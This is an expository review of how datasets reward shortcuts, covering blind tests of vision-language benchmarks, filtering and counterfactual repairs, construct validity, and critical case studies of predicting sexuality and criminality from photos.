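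*VMMU* (Dang, Vo and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 2,548 questions from Vietnamese school exams, driving tests and IQ tests, whose creators tried to keep only questions that need the picture. Gemini 3 Pro still scored 64.0% with the text alone, compared with 87.9% with both text and picture and 25.9% for guessing.

The ratio of these two scores, 73%, overstates how little the picture matters, because a model gets some answers right by luck in either condition. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, correct for this:

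blind retention = (blind score − chance) / (score with image − chance)

For Gemini 3 Pro on VMMU, the corrected ratio is (64.0 − 25.9) / (87.9 − 25.9), or 61%. The correction can make a big difference. Two benchmarks that Ye and colleagues checked had similar raw ratios, 0.83 and 0.85, but corrected values of 0.27 and 0.66.

A blind test of an existing model shows what it can already answer, but not what it could learn from patterns in the questions. To measure this, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose dividing the test questions into five parts, training a text-only model on four, scoring it on the fifth, and repeating until every part has been scored. The gain over the same model's score without this training shows how much it learned from patterns in the questions.

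| Benchmark | Blind score before training | After training on the other questions |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench (objects and depth) | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| VideoMME (general video) | 29.2 | 33.4 |
| MMMU (college subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 |

VSI-Bench's makers generated most of its questions from templates, and over half of the answers to its counting questions are "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, "books" is correct in 60 of the 64 questions that offer it, while "bookcase" is correct in none of the 42 that offer it. MMMU has few answer patterns like these, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the image. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to knowledge from the model's original training.

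A model can learn such patterns even if its developer never uses the test set. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions made from VSI-Bench's templates but about other rooms. Its score rose by 20.4 points with video and by 18.8 points without it. The first figure alone would have looked like a large improvement in spatial understanding.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, trained a small text-only language model on the public questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat every leading model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model had learned a great deal about ReXVQA's questions, which the radiologists had not practised on, but it could not have diagnosed anyone from an X-ray.

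Asadi and colleagues also found that the results of a blind test depend on its wording. When they asked GPT-5.1 the questions as if the image were there, it often described a picture it had never received and answered accordingly. When they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most categories. Benchmark makers who look for guessable questions by telling a model to guess may therefore miss some.

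### Knowledge, elimination or a flaw?

A model can do well without the picture by using subject knowledge rather than exploiting a flaw in the dataset. For example, a student who knows some chemistry can rule out two of four answers before looking at the diagram. Dang and colleagues think this explains most of the success without pictures on VMMU. They classified the answers Gemini 3 Pro gave blind (without the picture) and attributed 78% to subject knowledge or elimination. Another 10% contained a claim to remember the question, but only 54% of those answers were correct. Of the 253 questions with such claims, 56 matched the original exam exactly, and removing them hardly changed the scores.

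Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, went further by hiding the question and giving 12 language models only the answer options from text-only tests. All 12 beat chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The researchers then read the models' written reasoning for 180 of the ARC answers. Models sometimes used superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more often recalled facts, ruled out false options or tried to work out the missing question. When a model tried to work out the question, its guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time if it answered correctly and 9% of the time if it answered incorrectly.

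This is good evidence that some models reason skilfully from partial information, although written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and the models could have seen some questions in training. It is a weaker defence of a benchmark meant to measure vision. A high score based on medical knowledge and elimination doesn't help a hospital choose software to read X-rays, even if the knowledge is legitimate. The same score would be much less of a problem on a general chemistry exam.

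Relying on prior knowledge can also cause mistakes when models are given the picture. Dang and colleagues found that 42% of the errors that five leading models made with the picture repeated the answer they had given without it. Some of these matches may be chance, since two unrelated answers to a four-option question would match about a quarter of the time. But the excess suggests that models often repeat an answer that the picture should have changed.

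Dataset builders can write visual questions that models rarely answer correctly without seeing the images or videos. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contains questions about things a picture or video implies but doesn't show, such as why a person stops running after a bus. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them, while people scored 93.1%. Without them, the model answered only 4 of the 522 tasks correctly on all three attempts, and its correct answers were mostly to questions with two possible answers.

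Much of this is probably because models write their own answers instead of picking from a list, so they have no wrong options to eliminate, and because reviewers rejected most of the proposed tasks, keeping 522 of 3,466. But the blind test used one model without extra training, so it doesn't rule out patterns that Brown and colleagues' method might find.

### Training that does not require looking

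A dataset can also reward shortcuts during training that don't show up as low test scores. Ye and colleagues trained copies of a small vision-language model on geometry problems by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. Some copies saw the diagrams during training, some saw a plain grey rectangle, and some saw no image. All saw the real diagrams in the test.

The model initially scored 17.5%. Training with diagrams raised its score by 23.8 percentage points, training without images by 13.7, and training with grey rectangles by 12.5. More than half of the improvement from training with diagrams therefore required no visual information during training. For a larger model, training with grey rectangles produced 78% of that improvement.

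The models did use the diagrams when they had them, since no version improved by more than 5 points when the test left the diagrams out. So training made the models better at solving geometry problems with a diagram, but most of what it taught them did not come from looking at diagrams. The pattern was much the same on questions where the original model had already given a readable answer, so learning to format answers properly does not explain the result.

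Longer training with real diagrams even made one visual skill worse. After 400 steps, two copies of the small model had improved to about 44% and 45% on the geometry problems. But their accuracy at finding a named point and reading its coordinate in both of two matched plots had fallen from 45.5% to about 41%, a decline that a developer tracking only the geometry score would have missed.

### Filtering out the easy examples

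The simplest repair is to delete examples that make the shortcut work. In the cow and camel dataset, a developer could make the background useless for predicting the animal by keeping the 50 photos with unusual backgrounds and 50 of the others. This would discard 900 of the 1,000 photos.

AFLite, a filtering method from 2020, automates the choice of which examples to remove. It trains classifiers on part of a dataset, uses them to predict the labels of the rest, and drops the examples they predict most reliably. It then repeats the process, because each deletion changes how predictable the remaining examples are. The classifiers usually use the whole input, so a photo of a cow may be easy to classify because of the grass or because the cow is unusually clear. Filtering can therefore remove good examples along with misleading ones.

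Brown and colleagues adapted the method to use models that can't see the image, so that it targets only what the text gives away. For VSI-Bench, they also wrote filters by hand, which removed questions such as those about objects whose size hardly varies. The filters cut the benchmark from 5,130 questions to 2,362, and they released the result as VSI-Bench-Debiased. For the video model they had trained on similar questions, the scores changed as follows:

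| | With video | Blind | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original VSI-Bench | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| VSI-Bench-Debiased | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

Removing the questions that are easiest to answer blind should lower the blind score, so the wider gap is better evidence. The automatic method widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7, while removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4 on average. But the gap barely changed for models that had scored low when blind. The filters also changed the mix of questions, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues did not repeat their diagnostic on the shortened benchmark, so it may contain new patterns.

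Stricter filtering can distort a benchmark more seriously. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which eliminated about three-quarters of each of three benchmarks. Some of those answers must have been lucky guesses. Even if every question required the image, at least one of three models guessing independently would be right on 49% of five-option questions and 58% of four-option ones.

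The remaining questions are those that every model answered wrongly without the images, so a model that falls back on its image-free answer will do badly on them. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five options, GPT-5.1's score with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. The filtering probably accounts for part of that fall. Asadi and colleagues advise using the filtered scores only to compare the models that took part in the filtering, and even that comparison depends on the choice of models.

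### Changing one thing at a time

A developer can also add examples instead of deleting them. A counterfactual example either changes only the feature that should decide the answer, or changes an irrelevant feature and keeps the answer. With enough photos of cows on sand in the dataset, a model learns not to rely on the ground to identify a cow. Niven and Kao's reversed claims do the same for arguments, but only because the task guarantees that reversing the claim makes the other warrant correct.

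Ye and colleagues made counterfactual pairs of simple plots. In one pair, the first plot contains eight labelled points, and the model must give the x-coordinate of the lowest one. In the second plot, that point has moved sideways, which changes the answer to the same question from −1 to 6. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer both times, so it can't get both right.

They trained a model on 2,880 questions about such plots, with the same kind of reward for correct answers as before. On new plots with more points than any in training, its accuracy rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. Models trained with grey rectangles showed almost none of this improvement when the researchers compared them. Adding a caption containing the answer to the training images shrank the improvement by nearly two-thirds, because the model no longer had to find the point. This is strong evidence that changing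 the data can change what a model learns, at least for plots that software can generate with exact answers. Matched pairs of chest X-rays, for example, would be much harder to produce.

For text, Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns their software had found to balance the training data. They grouped examples by label and by whether the pattern was present, then retrained models on equal numbers from each group. Some of the methods they tried retrain only a model's last layer. Qiu and colleagues' experiments suggest that this can work because the network already represents the shortcut and the true rule separately, and retraining reduces the weight on the shortcut.

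This improved accuracy by up to 12.6 points on HANS, a test of inference in which two sentences can share most of their words without one following from the other. But in sentiment classification, the software found patterns in the data and no sign that the models relied on them, and correcting for them did not help. So it seems worth checking that a model uses a pattern before removing it, especially since removal can harm some groups more than others.

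### How VQA-CP acquired new shortcuts

Corrections can create shortcuts of their own. Models could do well on VQA, an early dataset of questions about pictures, by learning which answers were common. The second version of VQA added pairs of similar images for which the same question has different answers. VQA-CP redivided the existing questions so that the common answers in training differed from those in the test. For instance, if most training answers to one kind of question are "yes", most test answers might be "no", so a model that repeats the common training answer will fail.

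Damien Teney and colleagues reported in 2020 that most methods published for VQA-CP relied on knowing how the data had been split into training and test sets, often by favouring answers that were rare in training. On some types of question, even a method that generated answers at random beat the best published results. Researchers had also used the test set to choose between versions of their models, so it no longer measured how well a model performs under a change its developers haven't seen.

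The same thing could happen with the cows and camels. A developer who knows that all the backgrounds in the test are swapped could use the rule "grass means camel", which would score 95% without using any information about the animal. Putting half the cows and half the camels on each background is safer, because both the original rule and its reverse then score 50%.

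## How a dataset can make an ill-founded task look legitimate

Shortcuts can make a model look better than it is at a sensible task, such as telling cows from camels. They can also make an ill-founded task look legitimate, because a model that finds a shortcut will get a respectable score whether or not the task makes sense.

Paullada and colleagues use Schlangen's two kinds of definition to describe the underlying problem. Some tasks have an intensional definition, but no set of examples could adequately realise it, often because the theory behind the task is unsound. Rating speakers' honesty from recordings of their voices may be such a task. Problem legitimisation occurs when the existence of a dataset, or a good score on it, persuades people that the task is meaningful, feasible or worth doing.

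### What a good score seems to prove

Suppose annotators listen to clips from 2,000 job interviews and label each speaker "honest" or "dishonest". A model agrees with them on 70% of the held-back clips, while always choosing the more common label would score 55%. Its developers might reason as follows:

1. The model beats the baseline on held-out data.
2. So the recordings carry information about the labels.
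3. The labels measure honesty.
4. So software can judge people's honesty from recordings.
5. So it is worth building software to do that.

The score may be luck. On a test set of 20 clips, a rule with a true accuracy of 55% would score 70% or more about 13% of the time. On 200 clips, it would do so less than once in 10,000 tries. Testing many traits makes a lucky result more likely. An article from McGill University gives the hypothetical example of testing 18 personality factors on small sets of photos, where a couple would be expected to come out better than average. If 18 independent and worthless tests each have a 5% chance of looking successful, at least one will do so 60% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁸). Researchers can guard against this by naming the trait in advance and testing on more people. But of the 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*, only 16% came with uncertainty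 estimates or statistical tests for comparing results.

A score that survives these checks shows that something in the recordings correlates with the labels. In *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024) accept this even for the studies they criticise, which claim to read character from people's appearance, but they dispute what the patterns mean. Some patterns exist in the world, while others come from how researchers collected and labelled the data.

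*Shortcuts*, a 2020 article in The Gradient by Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen, Robert Geirhos and Claudio Michaelis, describes rats that seemed to tell the colours of a maze's walls apart. Rats have crude colour vision at best, and these were using the smell of the paint. In the honesty dataset, the interviewers may have called back the candidates they distrusted and recorded them in a room with an echo. The developers could check for this kind of problem by training a model on only the second of silence before each person speaks. If the model does well, they need new recordings, made in the same way for everyone.

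### What the labels measure

Researchers can't observe honesty directly, the way they can observe height. Social scientists call a quality like honesty a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct it is meant to measure. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) recommend that computer scientists adopt measurement modelling from the social sciences. Researchers using this method state how they think a construct relates to things they can observe, then test those assumptions.

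Height provides a simple case. If h is a person's true height, the nth reading is

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

where εₙ is the error. If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many readings will be close to h. But the errors don't always average out. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more. An honesty label has a similar problem:

label = honesty + systematic error + random error

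Averaging labels from more annotators reduces random error but doesn't remove a bias the annotators share. If they tend to distrust foreign accents, that bias stays in the average however many annotators there are. A large dataset whose annotators mostly agree can therefore still have labels that measure something other than what was intended.

Jacobs and Wallach start with reliability, meaning that repeated measurements agree if the thing itself hasn't changed. One respected teacher in New York got 6 out of 100 from software that rates teachers by their students' test results, and 96 the next year. They then divide construct validity into seven aspects, which become the following questions for the honesty labels:

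- Face validity: do the labels look plausible?
- Content validity: do they reflect everything that honesty involves, and nothing else?
- Convergent validity: do they agree with measures of honesty that researchers have already validated?
- Discriminant validity: do they differ from measures of other things, such as confidence?
- Predictive validity: do they predict something related to honesty that played no part in producing them, such as whether a candidate's stated qualifications are real?
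- Hypothesis validity: do they support interesting hypotheses about honesty, for example that people lie more when they have more to gain?
- Consequential validity: what happens to people, and to the idea of honesty, when somebody uses the labels?

A measurement can do well on some of these and badly on others, so Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree.

A model can be accurate on held-out data and still lack predictive validity. Some American health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. The software predicts what each patient's care will cost, on the assumption that the neediest patients cost the most. A model could predict these costs accurately and still misjudge need, because people with poor access to care cost less than equally ill people with good access. When Obermeyer and colleagues compared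 one model's predictions with patients' actual health, they found that Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy. Only 18% of the patients the model selected were Black. A test on held-out costs would not have exposed the problem, because those costs also understated the needs of people with poor access to care.

Comparing one measure with another can also give false reassurance. Courts in the United States use software such as COMPAS to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS counts a new arrest as reoffending, so its scores would probably agree with those of other systems that use arrests, but all of them would miss crimes that led to no arrest and include arrests of innocent people.

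The same question arises about what a benchmark score shows about a model. *Measuring what Matters* found that 78% of the benchmarks it reviewed defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so about 59% of the benchmarks had a contested definition or none. Only 53% came with any evidence of construct validity, by a fairly generous standard that accepted, for instance, benchmark authors' suggestions that their design better captured what users intend.

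In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank models in a similar order, and should agree less with benchmarks that measure something else. But benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly, and benchmarks for different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as benchmarks for the same ability. Accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions meant to measure social bias, correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model, so some may be presenting a reasoning score as evidence of fairness. Weak agreement does not prove that a benchmark is bad, however, since two benchmarks may use different but reasonable definitions of "bias".

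### From the label to the person

Even if the honesty labels were fairly good, it would not follow that the model's output tracks honesty. Let a be the correlation between the output and the labels, and b the correlation between the labels and honesty. The correlation between the output and honesty can then lie anywhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If a is 0.5 and b is 0.8, the correlation can be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.92. At the low end, the model has learned only the part of the labels unrelated to honesty, such as the annotators' dislike of certain accents. The correlation is guaranteed to be positive only if a² + b² is greater than 1.

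The developers should therefore compare the model's output with direct evidence of honesty, using speakers and settings that are new to the model, but this is difficult to arrange. Andrews and colleagues describe a lie-detection study in which the researchers knew who was lying because they had asked people to describe pictures falsely. The study had only four participants, and people who lie on instruction may sound different from people who lie to get a job.

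Andrews and colleagues set a higher standard for claims about biology. Researchers can control only for the alternative explanations they have thought of, and there may always be others, so a claim that one biological cause shapes both appearance and character needs evidence of the mechanism. This standard seems right for causal claims, but the more modest claim that software can detect a trait needs less support. Success on several independently collected datasets with well-validated labels would be decent evidence for it.

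### Whether a solvable task should be solved

Jacobsen and his co-authors argue in The Gradient that high performance can never justify a task's existence. Neural networks will often find some rule that works on a dataset, whether or not the task has a sound basis, so success is little evidence that the assumptions behind it are sound. Before researchers ask whether a task is solvable, the article advises them to ask, "should it be solved? And if so, should it be solved by ..."

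They don't provide a method for answering, and the answer depends on facts about use that are not in the dataset. Suppose a lie detector catches 90% of liars and wrongly flags 10% of honest people. If 10 out of 1,000 job applicants are lying, it will flag 9 liars and 99 honest applicants, so about 92% of the people it flags will have told the truth. An employer who rejects everyone it flags would do a lot of harm, even though the detector works. Checking references might catch most of the same lies and would give applicants something specific to dispute.

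### Four different defects

Calling a task "ill-founded" or "pseudoscientific" doesn't reveal what is wrong with it, or whether anyone could fix it. At least four defects are worth separating:

| Defect | Example | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| There is no coherent trait | A class of "abnormal" people that combines autism, drug addiction and criminality | Define a narrower trait, or abandon the task |
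| The labels do not measure the trait | Arrests as labels for crimes committed | Find better labels, if any exist |
| The inputs do not carry the trait | Speakers' names as labels for short audio clips | Use other inputs, which changes the task |
| The task works but nobody should do it | Identifying members of a banned religion from their phones' locations | Do not build the system, or prevent the use |

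Whisper's early training data paired audio with labels that included the speakers' names. The fault lay in this pairing, so better annotators could not have fixed it.

It can be hard to tell an incoherent trait from a badly measured one, because both produce labels that people argue about. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, offer a framework that helps. It has four levels:

- The background concept is everything people mean by a word such as "honesty".
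- The systematised concept is one explicit definition, for example "says only what they believe to be true about their work history".
- The measurement instrument is the procedure for applying the definition, such as instructions to annotators.
- The measurements are the labels that result.

Disputes about the definition are conceptual, and people who know nothing about machine learning can join them, while disputes about the procedure are operational. If nobody can write a definition that connects the word to anything observable, the trait is incoherent, at least for the dataset's purposes. In the interview example, the definition above seems fine, but the procedure is bad because annotators who only hear a voice can't know what the speaker believes, so their labels record how honest people sound. Spanton and Guest (2022), in *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?*, find a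 similar confusion between looking trustworthy and trusting others in a study of historical portraits.

Only the first three defects fit Paullada and colleagues' formal definition, and bad labels fit it only when no better ones are available. A dataset for finding members of a banned religion could be accurate in every row and still legitimise the task by making it seem like a normal engineering problem.

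Common fixes for biased data also fail to solve the problem in many of these cases. Sublime (2024) argues in *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* that reducing bias in the training data leaves the central error in place when developers have mistaken a correlation for a cause. Even if the honesty dataset had equal numbers of men and women, and equal shares of each were labelled "dishonest", its labels would still measure how people sound.

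### Why scientific and ethical faults often share a cause

Andrews and colleagues argue that researchers should not treat bad science and social harm as separate problems. When an organisation acts on a model's output, it acts as though some explanation of that output were true. If the explanation is wrong, the action is likely to hurt people.

Their example is a bank whose software disproportionately recommends refusing loans to Black applicants. By following the advice, the bank assumes that something about the applicants or their circumstances makes them less likely to repay. But the software may have learned from a period when the bank refused Black applicants arbitrarily, or set different repayment rates for different groups. In that case, the bank misreads the evidence and treats the applicants unjustly in the same decision. Investigating the pattern first could have prevented both.

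The two faults can also share underlying causes. Andrews and colleagues blame developers' lack of knowledge about the subjects they model, conference reviewers who often lack it too, and pressure to publish quickly. A researcher who has data and computing power can produce a publishable result after a few hours of programming and writing. A psychologist who knew the history of attempts to read character from faces might have stopped another such project on scientific and ethical grounds.

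*The reanimation of pseudoscience and its ethical repercussions* (Birhane and Andrews, 2024), which summarises the argument, says that the two kinds of fault "often" share reasons and remedies. They don't always, because a nonsensical model that nobody uses does little damage, and the system that tracks a banned religion is dangerous because it works, so better science would make it more dangerous. The argument rests on a small set of chosen studies, which illustrate the connection well but can't show how common it is.

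### How a task becomes established

A dataset can also gain authority from the way researchers use it, even if no model does well on it. In a shared task, organisers release a dataset and invite teams to compete on it. Paullada and colleagues criticise a 2020 competition in which teams used students' short written answers to rank them by IQ scores and grades, because setting the task implied that the answers contained enough information to do this and that IQ was worth measuring.

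Once the competition is under way, the scores mainly compare the teams with one another, and a team can publish a result if it does slightly better than the last one. People tend to read a high score as a sign that the task is nearly solved, and a low one as a sign that it is hard and needs better models. Both readings assume that the task is possible, so teams can compete for years without testing that assumption.

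Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, describe how rewards keep researchers working on a benchmark. The labs at the top of its leaderboard, a public ranking of systems, gain citations, downloads, prestige and public trust. Other researchers then design systems to compete on the same benchmark, which gradually becomes a standard. Branford and Kraft give the example of RealToxicityPrompts, which uses an automated service called Perspective API to score how toxic a model's text is. Researchers have documented biases in this scoring, but it has become an accepted way to classify toxicity and is part of larger test suites.

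Labels spread further when datasets are reused, and about four in ten of the benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* reuse material from earlier benchmarks or human exams. Researchers can easily cite a well-known dataset instead of arguing that its labels are valid. But popular datasets also attract critics, and auditors have found many of the faults in ImageNet and SNLI because so many people used those datasets. Branford and Kraft rely on examples and philosophical argument, so it is unclear how often a dataset's prestige protects a bad task from criticism rather than exposing it to more.

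### Objections to the criticism

*The Immortal Science of ML* (Andrews, 2025) argues that people bring theory into machine learning when they formulate the problem, choose and prepare the data, design and train the model, and decide how to evaluate it. In the honesty example, somebody had to decide that honesty was a trait, that two labels could describe it and that a voice might reveal it. The paper surveys and responds to the views of some scientists and philosophers who believe that machine learning can make predictions without any theory of what it predicts. If they were right, an unsound theory would not matter.

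Andrews uses "theory" broadly enough to include any knowledge or concept of the subject, so the reply is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that every prediction needs a causal explanation. Somebody who predicts the tides from moonlight can do without one, because they can check the prediction against the tide. A lender can likewise wait to see who repays. No later event tests a prediction of honesty or personality so directly, and only a theory connects the label to the trait. The objection is therefore reasonable for observable outcomes but weak for hidden traits.

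Goldenfein (2019) argues in *The Profiling Potential of Computer Vision and the Challenge of Computational Empiricism* that no theory of how faces reveal character has ever won stable acceptance, and that this absence allows the experiments to continue. The failure of any one theory doesn't discredit researchers who haven't committed to it.

Others worry that strict standards would stifle exploratory work, in which researchers look for patterns before they have a firm hypothesis. Researchers need to be free to fail in such work, and requiring them to prove construct validity before collecting any data would rule out a lot of useful research. The problem arises when people treat exploratory work as more than that. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, a critique of recommender systems, mentions the error of "mistaking exploratory research design for confirmed output". Researchers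 exploring honesty could state in advance what result would count against their idea and describe their labels as "perceived honesty", but releasing the data as a benchmark for honesty detection would go well beyond exploration.

The word "pseudoscience" can also mix factual complaints with moral ones. Goldenfein quotes researchers who say there is little work on judging personality from appearance because people confuse "is" with "ought", concluding that appearance doesn't matter because they think it ought not to. These researchers have a point. The Nazis' enthusiasm for physiognomy, the practice of inferring character from physical features, is a good reason to be wary of its revival, but it is not evidence that any particular correlation is false. Critics such as Spanton and Guest, and Sublime, move quickly between the two kinds of complaint. Separating the four defects helps, because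 the first three are mostly about whether the task can succeed and the last is about whether anyone should attempt it. Supporters of these tasks likewise can't infer that a system ought to exist from the fact that it works.

Finally, some researchers say they publish to warn people about what others could build. Andrews and colleagues reply that companies have predictably treated such papers as evidence of a new capability to sell. Whether a warning is justified depends partly on whether the capability is real. If it is, the people at risk may benefit from knowing about it, although researchers can often tell them without releasing the data or the trained model. If it isn't, the warning promotes a tool that doesn't work, and a government that believes it works could punish people for traits they don't have.

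## Test cases: predicting sexuality, criminality, intelligence, autism and personality

In a 2018 study, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University trained software to guess from photos whether people were gay or straight. They presented the work as a warning, writing that policymakers and gay communities urgently needed to know about the risk from such software. Their study is probably the best-known project claiming to find a hidden trait in a face or a piece of writing. The five cases below have different faults, and in some the research question is better than the dataset.

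### Sexual orientation from dating photos

Wang and Kosinski used about 35,000 photos of white Americans, mostly from dating profiles, and labelled people by the gender of the partners they were seeking. *A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2018), a master's thesis from the University of Pretoria, summarises their results. Given one photo of a gay man and one of a straight man, the software correctly picked out the gay man 81% of the time (an AUC of 0.81). For women the figure was 71%. Human judges who saw the same photos scored 61% for men and 54% for women.

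A second model received only the positions of points on the face, such as the corners of the eyes. With five photos of each person, it had an AUC of 0.85 for men and 0.70 for women, and the outline of the face alone gave 0.75 and 0.63. People can't easily change the outline of their face, so Wang and Kosinski took this result as support for prenatal hormone theory, which holds that hormones in the womb influence sexual orientation. They expected the same hormones to make gay men's faces more feminine and gay women's more masculine.

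Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell looked for simpler explanations by asking 8,000 Americans 77 questions, including some about their appearance and lifestyle. Straight women reported wearing more make-up than gay women, gay men and women were more likely to wear glasses, and straight men were more likely to work outdoors and, at most ages, to have beards. Answers to eight yes-or-no questions separated gay from straight women with an AUC of 0.70, almost exactly what the software achieved from one photo. The researchers also pointed out that the camera's position affects the apparent shape of a face. A selfie taken from below, for example, enlarges the chin and shrinks the forehead.

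Leuner repeated the experiment with 20,910 dating photos of people from many countries. As well as rebuilding two of Wang and Kosinski's models, Leuner trained a third on photos shrunk to a grid of 25 coloured squares, which show nothing of the shape of the eyes or jaw. With one photo per person, the AUCs were as follows:

| What the model received | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| The face, processed by a neural network | 0.68 | 0.77 |
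| Positions of points on the face | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 25 coloured squares | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The coloured squares worked as well as the facial measurements, so colour or brightness must have differed between the groups, perhaps because of make-up, lighting or skin tone. Leuner also suggests that dating sites may compress images differently and leave traces that a model can detect. Some of the score may therefore come from recognising the website. This is a serious possibility because every photo of a straight person came from one general dating site, while about 90% of the photos Leuner downloaded of gay men, and 93% of those of gay women, came from sites only for gay people.

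Other checks count against the simplest versions of the grooming explanation. When Leuner balanced the men's photos so that beards were equally common in both groups, the AUC was still 0.67, and balancing glasses gave the same result. Head angle correlated only weakly with orientation, at most 0.16. Leuner also tested photos in which Agüera y Arcas and two other people had changed their glasses, make-up or facial hair and the camera angle, and no model's prediction changed for any of them. But the test covered only three people, and a model that made the same prediction for everyone would have passed it. None of these checks rules out a combination of small cues.

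Differences between the two studies' results also weaken the hormone explanation. The outline of the face was among the most informative features in Wang and Kosinski's study but among the least informative in Leuner's. Wang and Kosinski's software performed better on men, while Leuner's performed better on women. If both datasets reflected the same biological difference, the results should have been more similar, although the people in them differed in age and ethnicity.

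Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024) later used much tighter controls to test whether software could predict political views from faces. They photographed 591 people in a laboratory with neutral expressions and no make-up or jewellery. After adjusting for age, gender and ethnicity, the software's predictions correlated at 0.22 with participants' political orientation, which accounts for about 5% of the variation between people. A face may therefore carry a little information about a person's political views even without grooming, but the study doesn't show that it carries information about sexuality.

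The main defect here, of the four that can make a task ill-founded, is that nobody should build the system. The labels are reasonable because they record people's own stated preferences, though Leuner left out anyone interested in more than one gender. The photos evidently contain some information about the labels. But at least eight countries had the death penalty for homosexuality when Leuner wrote, and a person arrested there because of a photo would be harmed whether the prediction was based on their jaw or their glasses.

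People choose dating photos to attract a particular kind of partner, so software that relies on those choices could fail on passport photos or street camera footage. Todorov argued that even discussing face-reading software might encourage repressive governments to try it, whether or not it works. Leuner replied that people need to know what their online profiles reveal, and that software can examine far more profiles than a human could. Both points seem right, which is a good reason to describe exactly which photos the software works on.

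### Criminality from identity photos

In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, Wu and Zhang (2016) defend an earlier paper in which they trained software to tell criminals from other men. They used 1,856 identity photos of Chinese men aged 18 to 55 with no beards or scars. The photos of the 1,126 "non-criminals" came from the web, and most were official portraits for the websites of organisations such as estate agents and law firms. Of the 730 photos of "criminals", 400 came from a city police department under a confidentiality agreement. The other 330 showed wanted suspects, although the paper's introduction describes the whole group as convicted.

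The best model was right 89.5% of the time, compared with 60.7% for labelling every man "non-criminal". Wu and Zhang concluded from this that criminality could validly be inferred from faces. They also reported that the "criminals" had a more curved upper lip, eyes slightly closer together and a smaller angle between the nose and the corners of the mouth.

*The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) objects that all the "criminal" photos came from the police and all the "non-criminal" ones from the web. Any consistent difference between the two sets would let a model get the right answer without learning anything about criminals. Facial expression is a likely difference, because employees posing for a company website have a reason to look friendly. Other critics had suggested that the model was detecting smiles. Wu and Zhang replied that their Chinese students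 and colleagues saw no smiles in the typical "non-criminal" faces, but admitted that these faces looked "somewhat more relaxed". That difference would be enough for a model to tell the two sets apart.

Wu and Zhang tried to rule out some errors. They assigned the labels at random and retrained the models, and average accuracy fell to 48%. This is good evidence that the models did not succeed just by memorising a small dataset, but it isn't evidence against a shortcut, because shuffling the labels also breaks their link with the source of the photo. They then added visual noise to hide traces left by particular cameras, which cut the best model's accuracy to 76.9%, but noise of that kind wouldn't hide a relaxed expression.

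Bowyer and colleagues ran an experiment to show how easily a dataset can produce such a score. They labelled 1,721 mugshots from an American government collection "criminal" and 1,721 photos from another face dataset "non-criminal". A simple classifier correctly labelled 95.9% of the photos held back for testing. They then gave it 689 photos from a third dataset, few if any of which showed people with convictions, and it labelled 63% of them criminal. The classifier had learned to tell the first two datasets apart, so its labels for the third were meaningless.

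Bowyer and colleagues found the same flaw in a paper by Hashemi and Hall that reported 97% accuracy. Its images of "criminals" were all scans of printed mugshots, while its images of "non-criminals" were all photos of live people from other datasets. Hashemi and Hall had noticed this difference but thought its effect would be slight. One of them later told Bowyer and colleagues that the two had agreed with the journal to retract the paper.

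Bowyer and colleagues go further and argue that predicting criminality from a face is impossible. They imagine five photos of one person: before the person thinks of committing a crime, after planning it, after committing it, in prison and after release. No way of labelling these photos "criminal" or "non-criminal" makes sense unless criminals are born that way or the face changes at one of these moments. Laws also vary by place, so someone who uses marijuana might count as a criminal in one American state but not in another.

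This is a strong argument against "criminality" as a fixed trait that a face could display, but it doesn't quite rule out a correlation. Poverty, for instance, might affect both a man's skin and his chance of conviction, and software could then predict convictions a little better than chance even though no face is inherently criminal. Bowyer and colleagues cite a Cornell University study, with photos from a single source, in which people guessed who had a conviction slightly better than chance. Its author thought the cause was probably something other than the face. Bowyer and colleagues suggest that researchers who remain unconvinced compare identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, or people cropped from the same group photo.

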